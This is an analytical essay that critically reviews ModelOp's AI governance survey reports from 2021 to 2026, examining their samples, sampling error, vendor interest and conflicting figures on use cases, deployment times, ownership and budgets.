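# ModelOp's AI Governance Benchmark Reports: Methods, Findings and Use

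## The reports, their respondents and their methods

ModelOp is a US company that sells AI governance software to large businesses. Since 2021 it has also published five survey reports on how such businesses manage their AI. AI governance here means the rules, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation decides which AI it may use and checks how that AI behaves. The first two reports, in 2021 and 2022, had the title *State of ModelOps*, after a word for the management of AI and statistical models once a company has released them into use. The reports of 2024, 2025 and 2026 are "benchmark reports", meaning that a company can compare its own practice with the answers of others. (In AI research a benchmark is usually a test of a model. These reports test no models.)

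A few terms recur in all the reports. A use case is one application of AI to one business task, such as a chatbot that answers billing questions, and a company counts it from proposal to retirement. Intake is the step when someone first records a proposed use case and submits it for review. In ModelOp's May 2025 webinar *AI's Time-to-Market Quagmire*, the company's head of product, Dave Trier, said that an employee with an idea often does not know whether to file it in the IT request system, on a SharePoint site or on a Confluence page, and ends up typing the same information into two or three of them. Reviews of risk, privacy and security follow intake. Production is the stage after development and testing, when the system is in real use.

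A governance platform is commercial software that keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, routes approvals, applies policy and monitors use. Gartner, a technology research firm, includes automating approvals for new use cases in its definition, so such software also handles intake.

### ModelOp's commercial interest

ModelOp sells an AI governance platform, and its surveys measure the problems such a platform is supposed to solve: scattered systems, manual paperwork, slow approvals and uncertain returns. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding that these problems are common.

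In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents called better enforcement of AI governance a key reason to invest in a ModelOps platform, and 76% rated cost reduction as at least a "very important" benefit of investing (ModelOp, 2021). Respondents could give either answer without intending to buy anything. Later editions promote ModelOp's product alongside the findings. *Responsible AI Governace* [sic] summarises the 2024 survey, recommends investment in governance platforms and ends with an advertisement for the company's own platform, ModelOp Center. The 2025 report includes a case study of a financial services firm that, according to ModelOp (2025), halved its time to market after adopting the company's software. By June 2026, ModelOp (2026) was promising buyers value ten times faster and average savings of $20 million.

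A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions go into the survey and which answers go into the press release than to make the answers themselves false. A reader of the press release cannot see either choice being made.

ModelOp collected the answers for four of the five editions with Corinium Intelligence, a firm that does research and runs events for data and analytics executives. ModelOp called Corinium "independent" in 2021, and Corinium's *State of ModelOps 2022* (2022) offered readers "an independent view". This independence was limited. ModelOp's 2021 press release credited commentary from seven industry experts and named outside employers such as BNY Mellon and FICO, but the list of seven in Corinium's *State of ModelOps 2021* (2021) begins with Stu Bailey, co-founder and chief architect of ModelOp.

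### Five editions in six years

ModelOp announced its 2021 report as the "first annual" one, and a second followed in 2022, but there seems to have been no report in 2023. Neither ModelOp nor Corinium appears to have advertised one, and ModelOp's catalogue, *Reports*, dates the three benchmark reports to April 2024, May 2025 and March 2026. When the series resumed in 2024, it had a new name and a wider subject. For one edition it also had a new partner, CDO Magazine, a trade publication for chief data officers.

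| Edition | Published | Partner | Respondents | Region | Known fieldwork details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State of ModelOps 2021* | April 2021 | Corinium | 100 executives at large financial-services companies | North America and Europe | Early 2021; 19 questions |
| *State of ModelOps 2022* | April 2022 | Corinium | AI-focused executives at companies with revenue of at least $1.8 billion; number not in the public summaries | US and Europe | None |
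| *Responsible AI Benchmark Report 2024* | April 2024 | CDO Magazine | Nearly 150 executives in AI, data, analytics and risk | Not stated | Survey plus a focus group of AI executives |
| *AI's Time-to-Market Quagmire* (2025) | May 2025 | Corinium | 100 senior AI and data leaders | North America | Some question formats, from the webinar |
| *The AI Portfolio Explosion* (2026) | March 2026 | Corinium | 100 senior AI, data and technology leaders | "Global" | None |

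The sources describe the 2025 respondents differently. ModelOp's press release lists respondents from finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, consumer goods, logistics, manufacturing, energy and retail across North America. Corinium's *AI's Time-to-Market Quagmire*, the download page for the same report, places them at "enterprise-level organizations". Pete Foley, ModelOp's chief executive at the time, placed the same 100 people at "Fortune 500 enterprises" in a blog post, *AI's Time-to-Market Quagmire* (2025). The Fortune 500 ranks the largest US companies by revenue, a much narrower group than North American enterprises. The three descriptions could all be true only if every respondent worked for a company on that list, which neither the press release nor Corinium's page states.

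The 2026 edition appears under two titles. ModelOp's catalogue calls it *The AI Portfolio Explosion*, while ModelOp's *Can You Scale AI Without Losing Control (or ROI)?* (2026) presents findings from 100 AI leaders under the title *The Expanding AI Enterprise 2026*.

### What ModelOp and its partners disclose

ModelOp and its partners distribute the full reports through download forms. Summaries are openly available in landing pages, press releases, blog posts, the 2025 webinar and, for some editions, an excerpt or adapted chapter. Most people who see a figure from the series see it in these summaries, so it matters what information about method the summaries include.

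The 2021 survey has the fullest description. ModelOp gave the number of questions and named some of the respondents' employers, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase. For 2022, the useful detail is the revenue floor, which Corinium's *Enterprise AI Maturity is Driving the Evolution of ModelOps* (2022) gives. For 2024, ModelOp's *Responsible AI Benchmark Report 2024* (2024) mentions the focus group but doesn't give its size, and CDO Magazine's *AI Growth Outpaces Governance* (2024) adds only that the executives came from "diverse sectors".

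ModelOp and its partners do not explain in any of the public summaries how they found their respondents, how many people they invited or what share answered. They do not mention weighting there either, the usual correction when a sample has, for example, too many banks. They do not publish the questionnaires. They also do not say whether two respondents could work for the same company. This matters because ModelOp's press releases present answers from 100 leaders as percentages "of enterprises", which requires each respondent to come from a different company.

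In the webinar, Jay Combs, ModelOp's head of marketing, explained that the 2025 survey's question on AI assurance (testing, documentation and reporting meant to show that a system performs as expected) was multiple choice, and that every respondent picked one of the same three options. The percentages for the question on who owns governance added up to well over 100, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. Another question asked how confident respondents were in tracing a system back to its code and tests. Combs said it is hard to know what those answers mean, since everybody might define the confidence levels a little differently.

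Commercial surveys can disclose more. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), which the compliance firm commissioned from the pollster Researchscape, has a short methodology note that gives the number of respondents (525, all in the US), the fieldwork dates and the minimum company size, and states that the results are unweighted. Dresner Advisory Services' *ModelOps Market Study* (2023) opens with a disclaimer that its respondents chose to answer an online questionnaire and do not represent "a scientific sampling of any kind". Such a disclaimer is easy to add and would probably fit ModelOp's surveys too, though one can't be sure without knowing how Corinium and CDO Magazine recruited respondents.

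### How much 100 answers can establish

Suppose, generously, that each edition had drawn its respondents at random. Chance alone would still move the results. This is sampling error, the accidental difference between a survey's result and the true figure for the population. For a percentage p from n respondents, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95 in 100 random samples of that size would give a result within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 50%. For 100 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points either way, and for 150 respondents it is about 8. A reported 55% from one of the Corinium surveys would therefore be consistent with a true figure anywhere between 45% and 65%. If the population were the Fortune 500, with one respondent per company, 100 respondents would be a fifth of it, and the margin would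 shrink only to about 9 points.

Comparisons between editions are less reliable, because both samples have sampling error. For two samples of 100 with results near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.139, or about 14 points. A practice that rose from 45% in the 2025 report to 55% in the 2026 report might not have spread at all. Breakdowns by industry are even less reliable. ModelOp's summary of the 2024 survey gives separate figures for government and healthcare but not the number of respondents in each. A figure based on 20 respondents would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

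The assumption that the respondents are a random sample is weak. The margin-of-error formula requires every member of the population to have a known chance of selection. A research firm surveying executives on AI governance hears only from those it can reach, who hold a suitable title and who think the subject is worth their time. Executives whose companies have barely started with AI, or who consider governance a nuisance, are less likely to take part. No formula measures the resulting error, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Its direction is also unclear, since volunteers might come from better-run programmes than average or might be the people most frustrated with their own.

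Corinium's *New Data Shows Why AI Governance Must Start Before You Build Anything* nonetheless generalises from the answers of the 100 leaders surveyed in 2025 to what "more than 80% of organizations in North America" have in their pipelines. The survey covered no small organisations, although most organisations in North America are small.

Even with a perfect sample, the answers could be inaccurate, because respondents report on their own companies and may not know the facts. ModelOp (2022) reported that only 5% of that year's respondents had full visibility into the models their company had in production. The other 95% were presumably estimating when they answered questions about those models.

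### 2021 against 2022

The first two surveys show how much results can differ when the respondents change. In 2021 the 100 financial executives reported an average of 270 models in production, and ModelOp's press release described AI as "already widely deployed in many large enterprises". A year later 52% of respondents told Corinium that their companies were experimenting with AI but had no models in production. Another 35% said their companies had models in some business units, and 13% said every unit used AI regularly. ModelOp (2022) wrote that most of the world's largest companies were "still at the start of their AI journeys".

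The two surveys probably covered different companies and perhaps counted different things; large companies did not stop using their models in the meantime. The results are also mathematically compatible, because if 52% of companies had no models, the average would still be 270 if the rest had about 560 each. The 2021 respondents all came from finance, and their 270 models represented "a wide range of model types". The 2022 question concerned AI, and Corinium's account of that survey defines the population by revenue and does not mention a restriction to finance. One of the executives it quotes, Frederique De Letter of Domino's, said that banking was the most advanced sector in managing models and that retail lagged behind.

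Corinium's 2022 article does not compare the two model counts, but it does compare budgets. In 2021, 51% of respondents had a dedicated budget for ModelOps, and in 2022 all of them did, a change that Corinium described as a "mass awakening". Chance cannot explain a rise of 49 points. Some of it may well be real, since 90% of the 2021 respondents already had such a budget or expected one within twelve months. But the change of population affects this figure as much as it affects the model counts, and it is odd that every respondent had a budget. Corinium defines ModelOps as starting when a company releases a model into production, yet more than half of the 2022 respondents had no models in production. They may have been preparing for them, or they may have counted general AI spending as ModelOps because the survey supplied that label. Corinium may also have looked for respondents who had budgets.

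The other 2022 results are less startling. Some 86% of respondents said their executives were demanding answers about the return on AI investments, and 38% said they could provide them. Finding staff such as model operators or AI engineers was at least "quite challenging" for 80%. When asked who looked after models in production, 48% named their data scientists, 40% IT operations and 32% dedicated model operators or engineers. These results are a believable account of what worried executives at very large companies in 2022, but they cannot be compared with the 2021 results to show a trend.

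The same caution applies, less strongly, to the two newest editions. Corinium's *The AI Portfolio Explosion* (2026), an article adapted from the report's first chapter, compares the 2026 answers with those from 2025 and presents the differences as change over the year. Both surveys had the same partner and sample size, but the 2025 respondents worked in North America, while ModelOp's *AI portfolios are exploding—but ROI isn't keeping pace* (2026) calls the later survey global. Neither company has said publicly how many of the 100 respondents in 2026 worked outside North America, or whether anyone took part in both surveys. A change in the mix of respondents can change a percentage even if no company changes its practices. If 70% of banks and 40% of other firms followed some practice, an all-bank sample would give a figure of 70%, and a sample that was one-third banks would give 50%.

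## Use cases and time to production

Respondents to all three benchmark surveys reported how many AI use cases their companies had in production. In 2025 and 2026 they also reported how many were at earlier stages, so readers can compare the number of ideas a company has with the number of systems it runs.

In 2024, according to ModelOp, 81% of respondents had at least one use case in production and 37% had more than ten, which leaves 44% with one to ten. CDO Magazine added that "some sectors" exceeded 100 use cases, but did not name them or explain whether 100 was the total for a single company or a whole sector.

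The figures for the next two years come from ModelOp's 2025 press release and the chapter Corinium adapted from the 2026 report. Generative AI, in the top row, is AI that produces text, images, code or other content.

| Stage | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 80% had at least 51 (generative AI only) | 67% had 101 to 250; 21% had fewer than 100 |
| Development | 90% had 21 or more, including those in quality assurance | 86% had 26 or more |
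| Pilot | — | 50% had 26 or more |
| Production | 72% had fewer than 20 | 60% had 6 to 25 in "scaled production" |

The 2026 report uses "scaled production" to mean sustained operational use, as opposed to a first deployment. The 2025 figure has no such qualification, so the figures in the bottom row are not directly comparable.

The 2025 production figures leave 10% of respondents unaccounted for. Foley reports in a blog post for ModelOp that 18% of companies have more than 20 models in production, which together with the 72% that have fewer than 20 makes 90%. The remaining respondents may have had exactly 20, or not known. Foley's "models" and the press release's "use cases" may also be separate counts, since one use case can need several models.

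Trier, who became ModelOp's chief executive in February 2026, reports in *The Industrialized AI Delivery Blueprint* that 94% of companies had fewer than 25 systems in production in 2026. If "in production" means the same stage as Corinium's scaled production, about 34% of companies had five systems or fewer.

The 2026 summaries disagree on whether the companies with more than 250 use cases have them in production or have proposed them. One of ModelOp's two landing pages for the report mentions a growing share of companies with more than 250 "in production". Corinium's chapter counts them as proposed, and ModelOp's other landing page, *AI portfolios are exploding* (2026), also uses "proposed" for the 101-to-250 bracket. If 94% of companies had fewer than 25 systems in production, as Trier's figure indicates, no more than 6% could have had over 250, so "in production" is almost certainly a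 slip for "proposed".

### Why the counts give no failure rate

Respondents chose a bracket for the number of projects they had at each stage when they took the survey. The survey didn't follow individual projects from one stage to the next, so dividing the number in production by the number proposed doesn't give a success rate. A company with 100 proposals and ten systems in production might have received all 100 proposals last month and be about to approve most of them, or it might have considered 1,000 earlier ideas to get its ten systems.

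If 80% of the 2025 respondents had at least 51 generative AI proposals and 72% had fewer than 20 use cases in production, then at least 52% were in both groups (80 + 72 − 100).

The 80% is a share of companies, so it cannot support the AI News headline "Why 80% of Projects Don't Reach Production", which ModelOp (2025) shared approvingly. ModelOp has since used a higher number. Trier, citing the 2026 benchmark report, says that 88% of AI proofs of concept (small trial versions) never reach production. ModelOp (2026) repeated the figure on 2 June without a source. Bracket counts can't produce such a rate, so it would have to come from a separate question, and neither Corinium's summaries of the report nor ModelOp's landing pages mention one.

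Other firms have published rates for projects. S&P Global (2025), a financial data and research company, reported that companies scrapped 46% of AI proofs of concept before production. Its sources included an online survey of 1,006 people in late 2024. Deloitte (2026), the consultancy, found that 25% of more than 3,200 leaders had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. This is not a failure rate either, because many of the other experiments were unfinished, at least in their owners' view. 54% of the leaders expected to reach the 40% level within three to six months.

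### Backlog and friction

ModelOp's staff have made a similar point. In the company's May 2025 webinar, Combs acknowledged that the long list of proposals might be "the natural progression of ideas coming to market". Trier agreed that some proposals never go ahead in any kind of data science and called this part of the innovation cycle, but thought too many were stuck for this to explain them all and attributed the rest to friction.

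In Trier's account, a team with a new idea does not know which reviews it needs. It asks five people, who send it to five others, and then it learns that a vendor's model must also go through procurement. Legal, risk and security staff have no common procedure they trust, so they let the system stay in a pilot but withhold approval for production. Skip McCormick, a technology executive formerly at Bank of New York Mellon, called the result "perpetual beta" in the webinar's chat. McCormick told Corinium that teams often build a model first and discover the company's rules on model risk only when they are ready to launch.

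This is a believable description of a large company, and the survey gives it some support. In ModelOp's *How Does Your AI Governance Strategy Stack Up?* (2025), the landing page for that year's report, 44% of respondents called the governance process too slow. It is less clear how much of the backlog is due to friction. Trier later said that process friction delays or kills 50% of AI projects, but presented the figure as ModelOp's own estimate and gave no method.

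The survey could not have supplied the answer. The number of proposals waiting at any moment depends on how many arrive and how long each one waits:

proposals waiting = arrivals per month × average wait in months

By Little's law, a backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, provided arrivals and departures are roughly in balance. Ten proposals a month with a six-month wait make a backlog of 60. Doubling the wait raises the backlog to 120, and so does doubling arrivals while the wait stays the same. ModelOp and Corinium counted only the backlog, so a larger count could reflect longer waits, more proposals or both. Arrivals had probably risen, because Trier said in the same webinar that AI proposals used to come from specialist data science groups and now also came from sales, marketing, finance and human resources.

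### How much portfolios grew

Corinium describes an "explosion of activity" between 2025 and 2026. According to its chapter, 80% of companies had fewer than 100 proposed AI and machine learning use cases in 2025, and a year later 67% had between 101 and 250. In the 2025 press release, however, 80% is the share of companies with *at least 51* proposed generative AI use cases.

Suppose both figures describe the same quantity. Then 20% of companies had 100 or more proposals in 2025 and another 20% had 50 or fewer, which leaves

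100% − 20% − 20% = 60%

with between 51 and 99. (The share would be higher if some respondents skipped the question.) Growth would then look less explosive, because most companies were already in the bracket just below 100. One that went from 95 proposals to 105 would move up a bracket, exactly like one that went from 55 to 240.

That supposition is doubtful, however, because large companies used other kinds of machine learning long before generative AI and presumably still receive proposals for them. If the 2025 total did include generative AI, at least 60% of companies had 51 or more generative proposals and at most 48 of all other kinds combined. That is possible, but the "fewer than 100" figure may come from a separate question that ModelOp did not publicise in 2025, or someone may have relabelled a count of generative AI as a count of all AI. Relabelling alone would make the number of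 proposals appear to grow. A company with 70 generative proposals and 40 others in both years would have answered 70 the first time and 110 the second.

The share of companies with fewer than 100 proposals fell from 80% to 21%. Sampling error on such a comparison is about 14 points at most, so chance can't be the main explanation for a 59-point drop. The move from North American to global respondents could account for some of it. Record-keeping could too, since a list of proposals gets longer every year unless someone removes the rejected ones, and a company that starts to record proposals properly will find more of them. Portfolios very probably did grow, but the published brackets don't show by how much.

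Evidence of growth is even harder to find in production. Foley reported that 18% of companies had more than 20 models in production in 2025, while Trier reported that 6% had 25 or more systems in production in 2026. Because proposals multiplied over that year, the stricter 2026 definition is a more likely explanation for the drop than a real decline in large production portfolios. The figures therefore don't show whether companies were running more AI than the year before.

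### Time to production

In 2025, 56% of respondents said that a generative AI project took six to 18 months to get from intake to production. ModelOp's press release reported this as "56% of generative AI projects", which is a different claim because each respondent gave one answer, however many projects their company had.

A year later, Corinium reported that most generative AI use cases reached production within six months, with one to three months the most common answer. Most traditional machine learning models also took less than six months. Corinium concluded that companies were now limited by how many systems they could run and govern at once, and no longer by how quickly they could deploy each one.

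The size of the change is unclear. If 56% of respondents chose six to 18 months in 2025, as many as 44% could already have been under six months. Corinium gives no percentage for 2026, only a majority, which could be 51%. A rise from 44% to 51% is well within sampling error. But if most of the 44% had been taking longer than 18 months, the improvement would be large. The publishers could settle this by releasing the full distribution of answers for both years.

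The two surveys may also have timed different things. In the webinar, Combs described the 2025 period as running from the intake of an idea until the system was in production "and being used". Corinium's article about the same survey gives the period as six to 18 months "to launch". Combs also listed continuing monitoring and auditing among the tasks that take up the time, though these come after a launch. The 2026 chapter refers to "initial production environments" and separates a first deployment from sustained use. It doesn't give a starting point, but ModelOp's landing page describes the period as "from idea to pilot and initial production". If respondents in 2025 measured the time to regular use and those in 2026 measured the time to first deployment, the second group would report shorter times even if nothing had sped up.

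Corinium attributes the shorter times to companies relying more on AI components from vendors, which leaves them less to build. This makes sense, but it would mean that the mix of projects had changed. Suppose a system built in-house takes 12 months and a bought one takes two. A company that builds three-quarters of its systems averages 9.5 months, and one that builds a quarter averages 4.5, even though neither kind of project has become faster. The explanation also requires reliance on vendors to have risen between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. The public summaries contain no figure for that, and 77% of the 2024 respondents already used at least a few vendor models.

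The faster times are also hard to reconcile with the number of use cases in production. In 2026, 86% of respondents had at least 26 use cases in development. If each took six months to reach production, a company with 26 in development would put about 52 into production a year, yet 94% of companies had fewer than 25 in production. Companies may abandon many systems before launch or soon after, or leave them at a first deployment that does not count as scaled. Most of the 26 may be only a few months old. Respondents may also have been thinking of finished projects, which in a young portfolio are mostly the quick ones.

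### Other surveys, and the figures for agentic AI

DataRobot, which sells software for building and running AI, found that deployment had sped up almost not at all. DataRobot (2026) put the average time to production at 7.5 months for generative AI in 2024 and 7.3 months for agentic AI in 2026. Agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps and call outside tools and services. DataRobot described the difference as "Two weeks saved", but 0.2 months is about six days, and the figures compare two kinds of system. *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (DataRobot, 2026) surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries, where approval may well take longer. DataRobot also sells its software to companies whose deployments are slow, so its survey is not a neutral check on ModelOp's.

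Roland Berger's *The AI value gap* comes closer to one. Roland Berger is a consultancy that earns money from advice on such projects, but its business is not governance software. Its survey of more than 200 executives in December 2025 found that 37% of organisations reached production within nine months, while more than half of those in Corinium's survey did so within six. The gap of at least 14 points is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, even if both samples were random, and it would presumably be wider if Roland Berger had also used a six-month limit. Different respondents or definitions of "production" could explain it. Still, the only survey here from outside the software trade gives less reason to think that fast deployment had become normal.

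The 2026 summaries give conflicting figures for how long agentic AI use cases take to reach production. ModelOp states that 60% get there within three months, while higher-risk ones typically take six to 12 months. According to Corinium's chapter, most take three to six months and only a small minority take more than a year. Read strictly, these cannot both be true of the same systems, because if 60% take three months or less, at most 40% can take longer.

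Loose wording may be to blame. Corinium's "within three to six months" could mean "within six months at most", and ModelOp's 60% could refer only to lower-risk agents, given the contrast with higher-risk work. DataRobot's average gives a rough check. If 60% of agentic projects took three months at the very most, the other 40% would have to average almost 14 months to bring the overall mean to 7.3:

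(7.3 − 0.6 × 3) / 0.4 = 13.75

That is longer than ModelOp's range for higher-risk agents. If 60% took five months, the others would need to average just under 11 months, which fits Corinium's version. DataRobot surveyed different companies, so this is weak evidence for preferring Corinium's figure. The safest version is the vaguer claim on Corinium's download page that generative and agentic projects "often" reach production within six months.

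## Governance maturity, ownership, budgets and tools

ModelOp blames weak governance for much of the gap between AI proposals and working systems. Its surveys also cover how well companies govern AI, who is in charge, what they spend and which tools they use.

### Self-ratings

In 2024, 15% of respondents called their AI governance capabilities very effective and 23% called them not effective at all, according to CDO Magazine's *Responsible AI Benchmark Report 2024 Uncovers Gaps in AI Strategy* (2024). ModelOp reported that another 53% chose "moderately effective". The remaining 9% may not have known or may have had another option. For automated enforcement, such as software that blocks a release until somebody has approved the risk review, 47% said their company's process was ineffective.

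These are opinions, and some respondents were presumably rating their own work. The 2022 survey shows that such ratings can be unreliable. In that survey, 56% rated their inventories of models in production as not very or not at all effective, yet 55% called their model governance very effective. Corinium noted that effective governance starts with knowing which models are in production, and suggested "a bias towards overstating one's governance capabilities" as one possible explanation for the mismatch.

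As few as 11% of respondents may have given both contradictory answers (56 + 55 − 100), but at least 50% of the 2022 respondents called their governance very effective without full visibility into their production models, which only 5% had (55 − 5). This may reflect inexperience as well as vanity, since more than half of the respondents had no models in production and may have been rating policies they had never had to apply.

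The 55% "very effective" figure from 2022 concerned model governance at very large companies, while the 15% figure from 2024 concerned AI governance among a different partner's respondents, so the two do not show a collapse in effective governance.

Schellman found a similar tension in its 2026 survey of US leaders, in which 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, while 27% called their governance programme fully mature. At least 47% therefore thought they could pass with a programme they did not call fully mature. They could be right, because an audit may not require full maturity, but the survey recorded predictions rather than audit results.

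A better method is to ask about particular practices and have someone else score the answers. The consultancy McKinsey did this with about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports the results, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, adds more figures. At level 1 of McKinsey's scale, a company has developed basic practices for responsible AI. At level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme. The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, and North America scored 2.2. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in governance.

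McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its scores are based on respondents' own answers. The scores nevertheless support ModelOp's general finding that most companies have started work on AI governance but few have finished it.

### Assurance and traceability

According to ModelOp's 2025 press release, 86% of enterprises "run the risk of inconsistent reporting and duplicate work". Respondents had not reported either problem. They had answered a question about where in the company AI assurance takes place, and their answers fell into three groups:

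- Teams or business units do the testing, documentation and reporting themselves.
- Teams or business units do the testing and documentation, and the enterprise does the reporting.
- The enterprise does all of it.

Only 14% gave the last answer, and ModelOp counted everyone else as at risk. Combs said in the ModelOp webinar that the mixed arrangement, with local testing and central reporting, was the most common. If every respondent gave one of these answers, at least 43% chose the mixed arrangement, because it was the larger of the two groups that made up the other 86%.

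In Trier's experience, testing and monitoring generally happen at team level, and Trier did not describe this arrangement as a defect. Trier said central management needs to see the risks, the performance and whether a system is producing value, but companies often fail to pass the most important measurements upwards.

"At risk" is therefore ModelOp's interpretation, and it is strained for the largest group, which already reports centrally. The warning about duplicate work is more plausible, since two departments could each test the same vendor's model without knowing it. But it is not a finding, because Corinium did not ask how often this happened or whether it happened less among the 14%. A week after the press release, ModelOp (2025) wrote that the 86% "lack enterprise-level AI assurance", which is wrong for any company that reports centrally.

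The results on traceability are closer to what respondents said. Most of the 2025 respondents had moderate or limited confidence that they could trace a use case back to its source code, prompt templates, guardrails and tests. Trier's practical test was whether a company could tell an auditor which version of a system was running on 1 August 2024, which data the company had tested it with and who had signed it off. A record that the system exists, with a document attached, would not be enough.

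Trier judged the market more harshly than the respondents did, describing a "complete lack of traceability". As a seller of software for this problem, Trier probably meets the companies that have it worst. But respondents who had never faced such an audit had little basis for their confidence.

### Who owns governance

In 2024, 6% of respondents said their company had a Chief AI Officer accountable for AI governance, and 66% said it had no plans to create the post. More than 60% placed accountability with executives who had broader jobs, such as chief information, technology or data officers, and 31% placed it with cross-functional teams.

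ModelOp described this as a lack of clear ownership and recommended appointing a Chief AI Officer or another dedicated leader. But a chief data officer who is responsible for AI governance is an owner, even if they have other duties. CDO Magazine reported that companies with a Chief AI Officer appeared to have larger governance budgets. If the 6% were the only respondents with a Chief AI Officer, this correlation is based on about nine people. Company size could also explain it, since large companies can more easily afford both.

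A year later, 46% of respondents named their Chief Innovation Officer as accountable for AI governance, and about 10% named legal or compliance. In a post for ModelOp, Foley presented this contrast as part of "a major shift" away from treating governance as a risk function alone. But respondents could choose several owners, so the 46% includes companies where the innovation officer shares responsibility with others, possibly including the legal department. The public results for 2024 also contain no figure for innovation officers, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift.

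McKinsey instead asked which function had primary responsibility. In the results that Stanford HAI published, information security led with 21%, followed by risk and compliance with 19% (up from 13% a year earlier), dedicated AI governance roles with 17%, and data and analytics with 13%. Legal had 6%, which brings risk, compliance and legal to 25% together, compared with about 10% in ModelOp's survey. One would expect ModelOp's figure to be higher, because its respondents could name several functions.

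The choice of respondents is a likely reason for the difference. Corinium surveyed AI and data leaders, while McKinsey included people responsible for risk management. Both groups may tend to name offices close to their own.

It is also unclear how many of ModelOp's respondents considered ownership a problem. In a post, ModelOp (2025) wrote that 42% of leaders cited unclear ownership as "the top barrier" to AI governance. But unclear ownership was not among the top four barriers Combs gave in the webinar, which were fragmented systems, manual processes, administrative burdens and regulatory hurdles. The 42% may come from a different survey or question, because the post attributes it to a "2024 AI Governance Benchmark Report", a title that combines the year of one survey with the name of the next.

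In McKinsey's data, organisations that gave responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6 on the maturity scale, while those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. McKinsey says this reinforces the importance of explicit ownership. The gap doesn't establish that appointing an owner raises maturity, because a company that takes governance seriously is likely to both appoint an owner and adopt the other practices.

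### Budgets

ModelOp and its partners published budget figures with a different definition or threshold each time.

| Survey | Purpose of budget | Had a budget | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ModelOps | 100% | 52% over $500,000; 12% over $1 million |
| 2024 | AI governance | 74% | 56% at least $100,000 |
| 2025 | AI governance | 100% | 36% over $1 million for governance software |

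ModelOp's reports use the $1 million threshold more than once, but a ModelOps budget could cover staff and infrastructure as well as software. In 2024, ModelOp reported the share of respondents with budgets above $1 million only for some industries, with 43% in government and 33% in healthcare. Of all respondents that year, 26% either had no governance budget or did not know of one.

As in 2022, the 100% figure in 2025 may mean that Corinium looked for respondents who had budgets. If so, every other 2025 figure also excludes companies without governance budgets.

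A rough calculation gives another reason for doubt. If the 36% applied to the whole Fortune 500, where Foley placed the respondents, 180 companies would together be budgeting more than $180 million a year for governance software. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts spending of $492 million on AI governance in 2026, so those companies would have to account for more than a third of it. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the respondents were unusually committed or counted more than software.

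The size of a budget depends heavily on what it includes. McKinsey asked about spending on specialist staff and legal services as well as technical systems, and 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. By that standard, $1 million is a small budget for a very large company.

### Manual processes, fragmented systems and platforms

In 2025, 55% of respondents still relied on manual processes such as spreadsheets and email for intake, and companies used an average of 2.4 systems or methods for it. Trier objects that when a company has several intake systems, copies of the same information diverge and become out of date. McCormick added in the webinar's chat that a company facing an audit then has to work out which system holds the official record. Using two routes can still be sensible, for example if a bank sends vendors' products through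 procurement and its own models through a risk team, provided that both end up in one inventory.

In ModelOp's survey, only 23% had standardised their intake, development and model management processes. This is close to the roughly 30% that McKinsey found at level 3 in governance, though the two measures are not equivalent.

Fragmented systems were the most prominent complaint in ModelOp's survey, with 58% of respondents naming them among the biggest challenges. In McKinsey's survey, the main obstacle to responsible AI was a lack of knowledge and training, at 59%, followed by limited resources or budgets at 48%. McKinsey's published list of answers doesn't include fragmented systems. Respondents can rank only the obstacles they are offered, so neither survey shows that its top obstacle would outrank the other's. The difference matters commercially because software can connect systems but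 does less for a shortage of knowledge. McKinsey argues that the necessary capabilities are "not something that you can buy and install".

The share of respondents naming disconnected systems fell from 58% to "more than one-third" by 2026, though ModelOp still presented them as a stubborn problem. If the 2026 figure was close to a third, the fall is larger than chance would normally produce. But Foley had described the earlier respondents as naming an obstacle to adopting governance platforms, and companies that have since bought a platform have less reason to name it. The question may also have changed.

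In 2026, 49% of respondents reported using commercial platforms for AI lifecycle management and governance. Corinium's *The AI Portfolio Explosion 2026* (2026) states that adoption "surged year over year" but gives no earlier figure. *Governance Day 91* (Sneider, 2026), a guide to maintaining a governance programme, reports a rise from 14% in 2025 to nearly 50% in 2026, citing ModelOp's press release of 11 March 2026. Sneider rates the survey's credibility as low to moderate because a vendor funded it.

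The rise from 14% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In ModelOp's public summaries from 2025, 14% appears only as the share of companies doing assurance wholly at enterprise level. The 2025 survey may also have asked about platform use and produced the same figure, which ModelOp did not publicise. If not, the comparison is between where companies did assurance in 2025 and what software they used in 2026.

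Some growth is still believable because every respondent in 2025 had a governance budget for the coming year. But ModelOp wrote that 48% of respondents in 2024 used "proprietary AI governance tools". If those were commercial products, use was already as high in 2024 as in 2026. However, CDO Magazine listed the same 48% under the heading "Reliance on Vendors", beside the share of respondents using vendor models, and described the tools only as "proprietary". They may have been AI tools that companies had built themselves, in which case the figure doesn't measure the use of governance software.

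Agentic AI gives companies more connections to track. Corinium reported that many agentic systems connect to between six and 20 external tools and services. ModelOp reported this as "nearly 20" at most enterprises, which is the top of the range. If the survey used a bracket of six to 20, it would include systems with only seven connections. Even seven may mean seven sets of access rights and contract terms to check, so the concern also applies near the bottom of the range.

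### Measuring return

Respondents had trouble showing the value of their AI in every edition that reported on the subject. In 2024, 39% rated their ability to report return on investment as moderately effective, and another 39% rated it as not effective at all. In 2025, 54% had budgeted for "AI Portfolio Intelligence", which Foley described as a way to track value and return across the enterprise. In 2026, about two-thirds had no automated way to measure return and relied on manual or projected figures, even for systems in production.

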